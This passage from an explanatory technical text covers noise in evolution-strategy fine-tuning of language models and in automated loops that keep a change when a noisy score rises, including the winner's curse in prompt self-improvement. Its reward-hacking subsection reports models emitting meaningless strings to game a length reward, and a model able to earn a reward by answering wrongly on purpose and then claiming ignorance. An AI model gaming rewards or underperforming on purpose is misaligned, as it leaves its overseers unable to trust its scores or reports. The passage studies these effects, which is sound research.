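The copy in the first row is better than the one in the third but scores lower. Even so, the weighted average is +0.49 for weight 1 and −0.12 for weight 2, so the update improves the model, and the small change to weight 2 is harmless. With four copies, the update moves weight 1 in the right direction only about 69% of the time, compared with about 91% for 30 copies and over 99% for 100.

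### Three sources of noise

As with benchmarks, the randomness in a model's answers and the choice of questions both add noise to its score. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (*Evolution Strategies at Scale*, 2025) made each copy's answers repeatable by having it always choose its most probable next token. Giving every copy the same questions also reduces the noise, but a small set of questions can still favour one copy by luck.

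The perturbations are the third source of noise. Each copy changes all the weights at once, so its score mixes the effects of billions of changes, and only averaging over many copies can separate them.

Even when the answers involve no randomness, scores do not change smoothly with the weights. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, moved a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gradually along one random direction and measured its accuracy on small Sudoku puzzles. Accuracy jumped up and down over distances much shorter than a typical perturbation, presumably because a tiny change in the weights can alter one token and therefore the whole answer. These jumps act like random error during training.

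Some versions of the method score each perturbation and its exact opposite, then subtract one score from the other. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that when the copies generate fresh answers, this subtraction reliably cancels the evaluation noise only at small scales.

### Why billions of weights seemed to need huge populations

The average of N perturbations still contains a lot of noise. Dailey and colleagues split an update into a useful part along the gradient and a useless part in all other directions. In the simplest case, where the score rises evenly along the gradient and has no measurement error, the useful part has an average length of α and the useless part a length of about

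α × √(d/N)

where d is the number of weights. With 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the model moves about 15,000 units sideways for every unit uphill. Making the two parts equal would take 7 billion copies per step.

According to Qiu and colleagues, previous evolution strategies used 10,000 or more copies for models with at most a few million weights. *Hyper-ES* (2026) still argues that searching all the weights of a large language model directly is ineffective and unstable, and that the search should cover only a small set of directions relevant to the task.

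### Training with 30 copies

Qiu and colleagues trained seven models on the number puzzle Countdown. For evolution strategies, they used 30 copies per step and the same settings for every model, but they tuned the reinforcement-learning runs separately for each one. All methods had the same total number of evaluations. The GRPO column shows the better of two group sizes.

| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
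|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.7% | 14.2% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4% | 11.2% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2% | 35.3% | 39.4% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

The first independent test did not reproduce the evolution strategy's advantage over GRPO. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used Qiu and colleagues' code for the evolution strategy but a different implementation of GRPO. On Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 53.0% with the evolution strategy and 56.4% with GRPO, while Llama-3.2-1B reached 15.2% with the evolution strategy and 37.6% with GRPO. Across two models and four tasks, GRPO scored higher in seven of eight comparisons,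 mostly by about 4 points or less.

For the Llama model, the two studies report similar results for the evolution strategy (16.8% and 15.2%) but very different results for GRPO (14.5% and 37.6%). Much of the evolution strategy's original advantage therefore probably came from GRPO runs that worked badly.

In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), Hoy, Wang and Pan found the opposite ranking with Qwen3-4B. After 300 steps, the evolution strategy beat GRPO by 1.5 to 5.2 points on four tasks. The developers' later summary, Cognizant's *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2026), describes the method as competitive with reinforcement learning in mathematics. Even rough equality is remarkable, because almost all of the method's movement is in directions that don't improve the score.

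*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced EGGROLL, a variant that builds the perturbation of each weight matrix by multiplying two thin random matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the thinnest version needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. A single perturbation can change the matrix only in a very restricted way, but the sum of many has no such restriction. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated that if the score changes evenly with the weights, the shortcut adds only 0.098% to the sampling variance at this width.

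#### Reward hacking

Qiu and colleagues also rewarded a model for short answers. Models trained using GRPO with a weak KL penalty or none sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, while those trained with the evolution strategy did not. They suggest that a trick is harder to learn if it has to work across many slightly different models.

That may protect against fragile tricks, but it cannot correct a reward that is wrong for every copy. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) used an evolution strategy to train models to report whether they know an answer. They had to reward correct answers as well as accurate reports, because a model rewarded only for accurate reports can earn the reward by answering wrongly on purpose and then claiming ignorance.

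### Forgetting and solution coverage

The sideways movement adds up as a random walk. After T steps, its expected length is about α√(dT/N). In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, α was 0.00075, the model had about 4 billion weights, and each step used 30 copies, so after 100 steps the formula gives

0.00075 × √(4,000,000,000 × 100 / 30) ≈ 87

The measured distance was 87.28. For 400 steps of training on all four tasks in turn, the formula gives 173 and the measured distance was 173.00. The formula doesn't use any information about the tasks, so its accuracy implies that nearly all of this movement was noise. GRPO moved the model by only 1.00 and 1.84, respectively.

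This movement does some harm. Over the four tasks, the model's MMLU score fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy but rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On an instruction-following test, however, the score rose 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell 1.3 points with GRPO.

Abdi and colleagues found that a model trained on Countdown learned nearly all it would learn within about 200 steps. Its performance on HellaSwag kept falling as training continued, and ended about 10% below its best. Once a model has learned the task, further steps add mostly noise, so stopping early is an obvious remedy. In Hoy and colleagues' tests, runs of 100 steps per task kept earlier skills fairly stable, while runs of 300 steps did not.

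Evolution strategies seem to preserve a wider variety of solutions than reinforcement learning does. Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, gave models up to 128 attempts at each mathematics problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. On GSM8K, models trained with an evolution strategy usually overtook those trained with reinforcement learning from two attempts onward, and the gap widened with more attempts. With enough attempts, Qwen2.5 models without either kind of training also overtook the ones trained with reinforcement learning, but not the ones trained with an evolution strategy. The pattern held for models of up to 32 billion parameters, although the larger ones were compared with published models that other teams had trained. Hayes and colleagues work at the laboratory that developed the method, but *Understanding Evolution Strategies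 for LLM Reasoning* also reports that evolution strategies gave broader coverage than GRPO.

### Why so few copies can be enough

Perhaps good changes are easy to find. According to *Neural Thickets* (2026), weights that improve a model on some task are densely packed around the pretrained model's weights. Thirty randomly changed copies would then usually include a few that are better than the original.

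This fits the start of training but not the rest. In Dailey and colleagues' Sudoku and Countdown runs, many of the 30 copies beat the current model at first. Later, all 30 scored worse than the current model at nearly every step, yet the model kept improving. Moving a short distance toward the best copy also improved the model, but more slowly than using the weighted average.

The scores can be informative even when all 30 copies are worse than the current model. Random perturbations of billions of weights have almost exactly the same length, so near a good setting, every copy loses roughly the same amount by moving away. Subtracting the average score removes this shared loss, just as GRPO removes a grader's general leniency, and the remaining differences show which directions are less bad. Dailey and colleagues tested this by scoring the same 300 directions at several distances. Directions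 that did relatively well far from the current model also tended to do relatively well close to it.

They then worked out the expected gain from one step. In simplified form,

gain ≈ α × S − α² × C / (2N)

S depends on how steep the slope is and how reliably it can be estimated from the scores. C is the total curvature, or how sharply the score falls away, summed over all directions. The population size, N, appears only in the second term, which is the score lost by moving sideways. Once N is large enough to make that loss small, adding more copies hardly helps. In the Sudoku runs, the gain per step levelled off at about 30 copies.

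The number of weights does not appear in this formula. A billion extra weights make no difference if changing them doesn't affect the score. So for 30 copies to be enough, moving the weights in most directions must barely change the score.

Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) propose this in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*. They found that a small population is about as likely to include copies that improve on the model at 7 billion parameters as at 0.5 billion, but they did not measure the curvature. Earlier support comes from Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), who showed in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* that adjusting a small number of combinations of weights can work as well as adjusting every weight. The best evidence may be the random walk itself, because the model moves 15,000 units sideways for each useful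 one, and this would ruin it if the sideways directions mattered much.

The number of copies needed varies by model and isn't always thirty. On GSM8K, *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* found that a 0.5-billion-parameter model got worse late in training with 8 or 16 copies but kept improving with 32 or 64. Models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters did about equally well with 16, 32 or 64.

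### Many copies scored once, or a few scored often

A developer with a fixed budget can test many copies briefly or a few copies thoroughly. Suppose the copies' true scores have a variance of V, and a single answer adds noise with a variance of E. With N copies and m questions per copy, drawn separately for each, the variance of the estimated slope is proportional to (V + E/m)/N. If the budget is B answers in total, N is B/m, and this becomes

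(mV + E) / B

The result is smallest at m = 1. Asking the same copy another question reduces only the noise in its score, whereas testing a new copy also averages out the effects of the other weights.

The difference is often small. If the copies' true accuracy varies by about 2 points and a single yes-or-no answer by about 50, V is 0.0004 and E is 0.25. Asking 100 questions per copy gives only 16% more variance than asking one. Since creating each copy takes time, 100 questions may well be the better choice. The variance doubles at about 600 questions per copy.

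Kaya and Hashemi tested one case of this trade-off. EGGROLL evaluates every perturbation and its opposite, and they changed it to evaluate each perturbation without its opposite. In 14 comparisons with equal running time, on models with up to 14 billion parameters, their version was significantly better in 11 and never significantly worse.

Developers can also divide the budget between more copies per step and more steps. Cho and Han (2026) showed in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* that one step with 30 pairs of copies gives the same average movement of the weights, and the same scatter, as 30 steps with one pair each at a thirtieth of the step size. This holds when the reward is smooth and its slope barely changes over those steps.

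Very small populations cause other problems. If the score is a count of correct answers, two copies can tie, and their scores then give no information about which is better. For Qwen2.5-1.5B with 16 questions, Cho and Han found that opposite copies tied 19% of the time. Standardising the scores is also a problem because, with only two pairs, the standardised values are always +1 and −1, whether the pairs differ by one question or by ten. Training with two pairs collapsed in all six combinations of model and task when Cho and Han standardised the scores, and in none when they did not.

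They attribute the collapses to losing information about the size of the difference. But they used the same learning rate in both cases, and by their formula the standardised updates for the 1.5-billion-parameter model were roughly seven times as large. Smaller steps alone might have prevented some of the collapses.

### Where progress stalls

As a model approaches the best setting, the slope flattens, but the noise in the scores need not shrink. In Liang and colleagues' model of this situation, a weight at distance x from its best value changes at each step according to

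next x = (1 − αλ) × x + α × (s/√N) × random number

where λ is the curvature and s is the noise from one copy. The pull toward the best value weakens as x shrinks, while the random kicks stay the same size. For small steps, the two balance at a typical distance of

√(αs² / (2λN))

Progress stalls at this distance from the best weights, however long training continues. Using four times as many copies halves the distance. Making each step a quarter of the size also halves it, but getting there then takes four times as many steps. Continually shrinking the steps, as Robbins and Monro required, removes the limit in the long run.

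The weights drift further in flat directions, but each unit of drift there lowers the score less. The two effects cancel, so drift in each direction eventually lowers the score by the same amount, αs²/(4N), however flat the direction is. This loss takes much longer to reach its full size in flat directions. A model can therefore improve quickly in the few steep directions and later get worse as noise builds up in the many flat ones. Liang and colleagues saw scores rise and then fall when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100 GSM8K problems, both with GRPO and with an evolution strategy. Standardising the scores makes this worse, because it enlarges even meaningless differences to the same scale as real ones.

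Larger perturbations can strengthen the signal, since they make the copies differ more while the noise in the scores stays the same. If they are too large, curvature makes the slope hard to estimate. In Dailey and colleagues' formula, the best perturbation size grows with the square root of the noise, so quadrupling the noise doubles the best size. In their Sudoku runs, a perturbation size (σ) of 0.001 led to much more progress than 0.0001 or 0.00025, even though the smaller values produced more copies that beat the current model.

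### Tuning a chess engine from single games

*Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation* (SPSA), which Spall introduced in 1992, works on the same principle with a single pair of opposite copies per step. Fishtest uses it to tune Stockfish's numerical settings. It shifts every setting up or down at random to make one version, reverses all the shifts to make another, and has the two play each other. It then moves every setting slightly toward the winner's values, or leaves the settings unchanged if the game is a draw.

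Suppose the better direction for one setting gives a 2-point Elo advantage in such a game, with the same edge (0.0029 per game) and standard deviation (0.35) as in Fishtest's matches. The drift in the right direction then exceeds the accumulated noise after (0.35/0.0029)², or about 15,000 games.

Tuning twenty such settings one at a time would take about 300,000 games. If the settings don't interact much, tuning them all at once takes only slightly more than 15,000, because each game's result helps tune all twenty, and for any one setting, varying the other nineteen adds very little to the luck already in each game.

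Malladi and colleagues applied the same idea to language models in 2023 in a method called MeZO. Cho and Han note that MeZO worked with one pair per step when the reward was the probability the model gave to the right answer. That probability varies smoothly, so the two scores in a pair almost never tie.

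## Loops that keep a change when the score rises

Many automated loops try one change at a time and keep all of it if the score rises. Stockfish's developers play tens of thousands of games before they accept a change, but these loops often keep or reject one after a single noisy comparison. Their logs can then show steady progress even when nothing has improved.

### Autoresearch

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released *autoresearch*, a small program in which an AI agent tries to improve the training of a language model. The agent edits the training code, trains a small model for exactly five minutes, and measures how well the model predicts text it was not trained on. If the model's loss on that text is lower than the best so far, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it discards the edit and tries something else. According to the website Garry's List,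 one GPU runs about 100 experiments in a night.

Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found 20 that improved training. Together, these changes sped up the training of a larger model by 11%. According to adlrocha's blog post *Auto-research*, the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

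The result on the larger model is the best evidence that the loop worked, because that measurement played no part in choosing the changes. The result also makes two kinds of systematic error less likely, where an edit helps only during the first five minutes of training or only on the GPU in use. But the test covered all 20 changes at once, so it doesn't show how many of them contributed.

Luck alone would have produced several kept changes. If none of the 700 changes had any effect, the scores would differ only by chance, and the nth trial would have a 1/(n + 1) probability of beating the original and every earlier trial. Over 700 trials, these probabilities add up to about six new records. Real improvements can lead to more false ones, because a newly kept version with an ordinary score is easier to beat than one with a lucky score. But most changes probably make the model worse, which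 reduces the number of false records.

At least one change that Karpathy's agent kept was luck. His launch post plotted 83 experiments, 15 of which the agent had kept. In a Hacker News thread started by simonpure, a commenter noticed that the last improvement on the plot was a change of random seed from 42 to 137. A new seed does not improve the recipe, and there is no reason to expect the gain to carry over to a larger model. Gains from luck can easily be as large as the gains a developer is looking for, as in the experiment by Thomas.

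Kahn also describes an overnight run by Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, who reported a 19% improvement after 37 experiments on company data. If this figure comes from the same score used to select the changes, it is probably too high.

Karpathy wrote that a swarm of agents could improve any metric that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate". But scores that are quick to compute are often noisy, because they use few questions or a short training run. Karpathy expects AI laboratories to try the most promising ideas on larger and larger models. This would also help with the noise, since each idea would have to pass several tests, as a change to Stockfish does.

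### The winner's curse

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) work out how much of a winning score is luck when a loop compares K candidate changes and picks the one with the highest score. Suppose the candidates' true effects have a standard deviation of s, and each measurement adds independent noise with a standard deviation of e.

Variances add, so the measured effects have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²). The highest of K measurements exceeds the average by κ√(s² + e²), where κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. Only a fraction s²/(s² + e²) of the variance comes from true differences, and on average the same fraction of the winner's lead is real. The lead therefore splits into two parts:

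real lead over the average candidate = κs² / √(s² + e²)

illusory lead = κe² / √(s² + e²)

Plant and animal breeders have long used the first formula to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in their offspring.

Suppose a loop tests four candidates on 64 questions, and the candidates' true effects have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If each candidate disagrees with the incumbent on about 10% of questions, the difference between their scores has a variance of about 0.1 per question, and the noise in the measured difference has a standard deviation of √(0.1/64), or 3.95 points. On average, the winner scores 4.2 points above the mean of the four candidates. About 0.25 points of this lead are real, and 3.9 come from noise.

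Changing only the random seed is the extreme case, with s = 0, so the whole lead is due to noise and equals κe. In Thomas's experiment, the loss had a standard deviation of about 0.012 across seeds, so the best of ten seeds would look about 0.018 better than the average without any improvement to the recipe.

#### When most changes are harmful

The winner's real lead is its lead over the average candidate, which may be worse than the incumbent. If the average candidate in the example lowers the true score by 1 point, the winner lowers it by 0.75 points but appears to raise it by 3.2 points. A loop that keeps every winner with a positive measured gain will accept a change in 87% of rounds and lose about 0.7 points each time it does.

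To decide whether a change is worth keeping, we can combine its score with what we know about candidates in general. If μ is the average true effect, the best estimate for a candidate is

μ + s²/(s² + e²) × (measured effect − μ)

In the example, the fraction s²/(s² + e²) is only 6%. A candidate that appears to gain 5 points therefore has an expected effect of −1 + 0.06 × 6, or about −0.6 points. The estimate is positive only if

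measured gain > −μe²/s²

which here means a gain of more than 15.6 points. A winner clears that threshold about once in 11,000 rounds, so a loop with 64 questions can't realistically improve this system. With 1,000 questions, the noise falls to 1 point and so does the threshold, and the loop finds a change worth keeping in about 28% of rounds.

If the average candidate has no effect, μ and the threshold are both 0, so it makes sense to keep any winner that scores higher than the incumbent.

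The calculation assumes that the candidates' errors are independent. In Hu and Tang's experiments, about half the noise was shared by all candidates in a round, because the loop compared them with the same incumbent on the same questions. If the incumbent does badly on those questions by chance, every candidate looks better. Shared noise does not affect which candidate wins, so it adds nothing to the winner's lead over the others. With half the noise shared, the illusory part in the example falls from 3.9 to 2.7 points.

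### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang tested this theory on loops in which a language model improves its own instructions. In each round, the model reads its current instruction and four questions it answered wrongly, then writes four new versions of the instruction. A program scores each version on a *selection set*, the items used to choose which change to keep, and adopts the best one if it beats the current instruction. The selection set stays the same for all 20 rounds. Hu and Tang measured the true effects on 600 held-out questions.

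The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each loop began with a single sentence, such as "Classify the question."

In a first set of runs, Hu and Tang measured the true effect of every rewrite. On TREC, at least 75% of the first rewrites were improvements, unsurprisingly given how little detail the original instruction contained. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the model and task, and the average effect ranged from −0.2 to −13.5 points. Using a stronger model to write the new versions made little difference to these figures. When Hu and Tang picked winners using only 16 questions, between 1 and 51% of the winner's measured lead over the average candidate was real.

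The hypotheses for the main experiment were fixed in advance. The experiment compared loops with selection sets of different sizes, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and eight random seeds per setting. With 16 selection questions, the final instruction's score was 13 to 20 points higher than its held-out accuracy. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

Held-out gains were more mixed. On TREC, the larger selection set raised the gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one. On GSM8K, no method gained more than 3.1 points, and the size of the selection set made no clear difference. On Banking77, the score used for selection rose by 12.5 points in loops with 16 questions, but held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, a loss too small to distinguish from no change.

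#### Starting from a good instruction

The reports were especially misleading when there was little left to improve. Hu and Tang started a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from a competent instruction it had written in an earlier run. They also tested GEPA, a widely used program that improves prompts by having a language model reflect on failures, and started it from its own best result. The table shows gains in points.

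| Loop and task | Reported, 16 items | Held-out | Reported, 256 items | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

The Qwen rows come from only four seeds. Hu and Tang added four more after seeing the results. Across all eight seeds, a selection set of 16 questions overstated the gain by 16.3 points on TREC and 11.5 on Banking77, while a set of 256 questions overstated both by about 1.5 points. The table does not cast doubt on the published claims for GEPA, which rest on separate test sets, but it does apply to a developer who measures progress by GEPA's validation score.

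#### How a lucky score protects the incumbent

Hu and Tang's loops did not collapse, even though losing 0.7 points with each accepted change should eventually ruin the instruction. They suggest an explanation they call *lock-in*. An instruction that won partly by luck keeps its lucky score for as long as the loop reuses the same questions, and a new candidate without the same luck has to make up the difference before the loop will accept it. After the first ten rounds, the current instruction's score was too high by 13.6 points with 16 questions, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256.

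Lock-in would keep out harmful changes as well as good ones. About 14% of the candidates in later rounds were better than the incumbent by less than 2 points, and the loops accepted almost none of them. The measured gains of later commits were also inflated less than the theory predicts for fresh questions, by 5.2 points instead of 9.7 with a 16-question selection set. Both findings are consistent with lock-in, though Hu and Tang did not isolate it from other causes. Rewrites of one instruction resemble each other, so a candidate may well share some of the incumbent's luck.

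### Stricter acceptance rules

A loop can demand better evidence before it keeps a change, with the aim of keeping fewer harmful ones. Hu and Tang compared three such rules with *greedy* acceptance, which keeps any winner that scores higher than the incumbent. None of the three reliably improved the final result.

One rule accepted a change only if it passed McNemar's test at a one-sided 5% level. On 16 questions, a candidate passes if it correctly answers at least five that the incumbent got wrong and misses none that the incumbent got right. If it misses one, it needs more than five gains to pass. Few real improvements are that large, and the rule missed most of the available gain on TREC. Loops using it ended 7.4 points below greedy acceptance with the smaller model and 12.3 points below with the larger one.

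Under another rule, the loop chose a winner on half of the selection set and kept it only if it also beat the incumbent on the other half. This protects against the winner's curse, but with only eight questions in each half, both decisions are noisier. These loops ended on average 1.6 points below greedy, with a standard error of 1.2.

The remaining rule used the threshold formula, with μ and s taken from a pilot run in which Hu and Tang had measured every candidate's true effect. It ended 2.1 points below greedy on average, with a standard error of 1.1. It did worst on GSM8K, where the values came from a single pilot run.

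The formula is correct for a single decision, but it did not help because the scores are too coarse for it to make much difference. For the smaller model on TREC, the pilot gave an average effect of −9.4 points for later rewrites, with a standard deviation of 7.1. If the variance per question is 0.1, the noise on 16 questions is 7.9 points and the threshold is about 12 points. A candidate then needs two more right answers than the incumbent, whereas greedy acceptance requires one. Lock-in may also have made greedy acceptance stricter than it looks.

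The 95% interval for the threshold rule runs from 4.3 points worse than greedy to 0.1 points better, so the rule is unlikely to help much on average in these settings. However, the loops were improving very short instructions, and on TREC much of the progress came from the first few changes. A strict rule might be more useful in a loop that runs for months on an already good system. Better proposals helped much more. When Qwen2.5-14B wrote the instructions for the smallest model, the gains on TREC rose to between 26 and 33 points.

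### Scoring the incumbent again

A loop can avoid lock-in by rescoring the incumbent on new questions each time it tests a candidate. *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature* (Li, 2026) compares this with *caching*, where the incumbent keeps the score it won with. Autoresearch, which trains once per edit, uses caching. A loop that reuses a selection set does too if the model always answers a question the same way, because rescoring the incumbent would give the same result.

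A cached score can only rise, and each new record is more likely to include some luck. Re-scoring the incumbent every round removes the old luck, but a good incumbent can then get a low score by chance in any round. If the loop tests it against a hundred slightly worse candidates, one of them will probably win.

Li simulated both methods and a simpler one, which draws many independent candidates and picks the one with the highest score. The table shows the true quality of the result, in standard deviations above the average candidate the proposer would produce without selection. The noise in a single score has a standard deviation of one in the same units.

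| Evaluations | Independent candidates | Cached score | Re-scored incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.45 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 512 | 2.16 | 2.03 | 1.17 |
| 8,192 | 2.69 | 3.52 | 1.14 |
| 32,768 | 2.92 | 4.26 | 1.13 |

At every budget, caching led to better candidates than re-scoring did. The search that re-scored candidates stopped improving after a few hundred evaluations. Caching's recorded scores were far too high, though. After 8,192 evaluations, the recorded score was about 7.1 when the true quality was about 3.5, a gap of 3.62.

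The simulation has no upper limit on quality, which favours caching in long runs. In an exploratory search with a language model, caching did not outperform re-scoring within 400 evaluations. The score reported with caching was still too high, and the error was up to three times as large as the gain from testing each candidate on more problems.

#### Noise as a temperature

Li's theory explains why the re-scored search stops improving. If candidate A is better than candidate B by Δ, A will usually win a comparison, but noise sometimes lets B win. For noise of a convenient shape, the probability that A wins is

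1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

where β is large when the scores are precise and small when they are noisy. Dividing A's chance of winning by B's gives e^(βΔ). In the long run, selection therefore multiplies the time the search spends at A, relative to B, by this factor.

The same formula appears in physics, where a system spends less time in states of high energy, and temperature determines how strong that preference is. Noise in the scores plays the role of temperature. The hotter the search, the less it favours good candidates. For normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of σ per score, and small changes, Li derives

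β = 2/(√π × σ) ≈ 1.13/σ

If each score is off by about 4 points, β is 0.28 per point, and selection favors a candidate that is 10 points better by a factor of e^2.8, or about 17. But suppose undirected editing would produce the worse candidate a hundred times as often, because there are many more ways to write a mediocre program than a good one. Selection reduces that ratio from 100 to about 6, so the search still spends most of its time at the worse candidate.

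The search reaches a plateau when the improvement from selection balances the damage from random edits. If the quality of unselected candidates is normally distributed with a mean of μ₀ and a standard deviation of σ₀, the average quality at the plateau is

μ₀ + βσ₀²

With μ₀ = 0 and the simulation's other values, this comes to 1.13, which matches the last row of the table. Testing on four times as many questions halves the noise and so doubles β. Running the loop longer does not raise the plateau.

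The derivation assumes that edits are *reversible*, meaning that without selection, the proposer would move from program A to program B as often as from B to A in the long run. Language models don't necessarily edit programs this way, so Li tested whether the predictions hold anyway.

### Li's registered tests

For each test, Li first let a language model edit programs repeatedly without any selection. Li used the spread of quality among these programs to predict a plateau, and recorded each prediction before starting the search. The search then ran six times for each sample size. In most tests, Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote programs for bin packing, which means fitting items into as few containers as possible. One setting used the travelling salesman problem, which means finding a short route through many cities.

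| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The score after 150 steps matches the calculated plateau | Failed on bin packing. All 16 results were too low when the model edited programs, and 7 of 8 were too high when it rewrote them |
| Testing on more problems gives better programs | Held in 6 of 7 settings |
| Rewriting reaches at least 95% of the predicted gain, and small edits at most 85% | Passed |
| The resemblance between old and new programs predicts the exact percentage | Passed in both settings, but one failed after a statistical correction |
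| With small edits, programs selected by a search are harder to improve than others of equal quality | Passed, but narrowly failed after a correction |
| Slow convergence explains why searches with edits fall short | Rejected in all four tests that started from a good program. Other tests gave mixed or inconclusive results |
| Selected programs later lose more quality than equally good unselected ones | Inconclusive over the first 50 steps, which was the main test. Passed over steps 100–150 and narrowly over steps 250–300 |
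| The relation found in bin packing also holds for prompts | The predicted direction failed, and the exact prediction failed in one of two settings |

Almost any theory predicts that testing on more problems will help, so the second row only weakly supports this one. The theory's distinctive prediction is the calculated level, and it failed. On bin packing, searches that edited programs achieved 62 to 88% of the predicted gain on average, while those that rewrote programs achieved 109 to 119%. The predictions were much further off in the prompt experiment, where the task was to count letters. The theory predicted accuracies of 47% and 67% in the experiment's two settings, but the searches reached 76% and 78%. Part of this difference may be luck, because Li tested each prompt once and reused the stored answers.

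The tests still support the less precise warning that a re-scored loop can make a program worse. Li started some searches from a very good bin-packing program, with a quality of 0.956. With small edits and samples of 4 or 16 problems, the average quality fell to between 0.950 and 0.952 after 300 steps, below the predicted plateau in all four cases. It fell even though the loop accepted each change only if it beat the incumbent on fresh problems. It is unclear whether these searches would eventually have reached the predicted level, because searches from different starting points had not converged when the tests ended.

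### Comparing the remedies

#### A second seed

*AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that first measures how much scores vary between random seeds. If an apparent improvement is within that range, the agents repeat the training run with a second seed before they accept the change. Larger improvements need no repeat, which saves computing time.

If a change is worthless and the incumbent has been scored only once, the changed version beats that score half of the time. The chance that two independent runs of the changed version both beat it is one third, because the incumbent's score must be the lowest of the three, and each is equally likely to be the lowest. If the loop also retrains the incumbent for the second comparison, the chance falls to a quarter. Requiring a second win is a modest filter against worthless changes in general. It works better against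 changes like the switch to seed 137, because the gain comes from that seed and disappears when the second run uses a different one.

The team reached a given loss in 34 experiments on Karpathy's training task, while autoresearch needed 65. Starting from a model it had already improved, the team found seven more improvements, while autoresearch found none in 100 experiments. These results don't show that the second seed helped, because the team also had nine agents that discussed each other's proposals and kept records of failed ideas, and any of this could explain the difference. The number of accepted improvements is also a poor measure of progress, for the reasons Hu and Tang describe.

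#### Fresh or larger selection sets

Drawing new questions in every round stops an incumbent from benefiting repeatedly from the same lucky questions. This makes the reported scores more accurate but does not necessarily lead to better results. When Hu and Tang tried it in one setting, with three seeds, the final gain was no higher. Li's simulations and the bin-packing runs also show that an incumbent can lose its place through bad luck.

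A larger selection set reduces the noise itself, but it uses up computing that could pay for more candidates. The formulas for the winner's curse show the trade-off in the earlier example, where candidates differ by about 1 point:

| Candidates | Questions for each | Real lead | Illusory lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 0.25 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 64 | 0.43 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 256 | 0.46 | 1.8 |

The last two options use the same number of evaluations and produce almost the same real lead. The one with more questions measures much more accurately what the loop has achieved. It also uses less computing overall if each candidate takes a lot of computing to write.

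In experiments with two prompt optimisers, a larger validation set did not always lead to a better result. With GEPA, 16 and 256 validation questions led to about the same true improvement for the same number of evaluations, because the smaller set allowed GEPA to test about ten times as many candidates. MIPROv2 chooses among a fixed pool of instructions, so it could not use the saved evaluations to test more candidates. On TREC, its true gain was 11.4 points with 256 questions and 5.8 with 16, though the larger set required sixteen times as many evaluations.

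#### More independent starts

A loop that builds on its current best version may be building on a mistake that scored well by luck. Independent attempts avoid this risk, and Li's experiments suggest when they are worthwhile. On bin packing, repeated editing beat the best of 300 independent programs when the model was given a neutral instruction to improve the program. The independent programs did better when the instruction was to rewrite it, because each rewrite kept little of the old program. They also did better on the travelling salesman problem when each test used 16 problems or fewer. Edits there usually damaged the program, so the noisy loop's program got worse, while a few of the independent attempts were very good.

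Hu and Tang's results support the same conclusion for short instructions. When Qwen3.5-4B started from one sentence, 90 to 112% of the final gain came in the first round, and later rounds added little or reduced the gain. A developer starting from a short instruction might do better to write many first rewrites, then test the best few on a larger set of new questions. Neither study tested this combination.

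#### A held-out set for reporting

None of these methods makes the winning score a reliable measure of progress, so a developer still needs a held-out set. Hu and Tang found that testing the first and latest instructions on 64 held-out questions removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a loop with 16 selection questions uses to score its candidates.

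An error of 5.7 points is still about as large as many of the gains, and measuring an improvement of a few points takes a few hundred questions. The held-out set also stops being reliable if developers act on its results too often. If a developer runs ten loops and keeps the one with the highest held-out score, the held-out questions have been used for selection, and the chosen loop's score on them will be too high as well.

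## User ratings as a training signal: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

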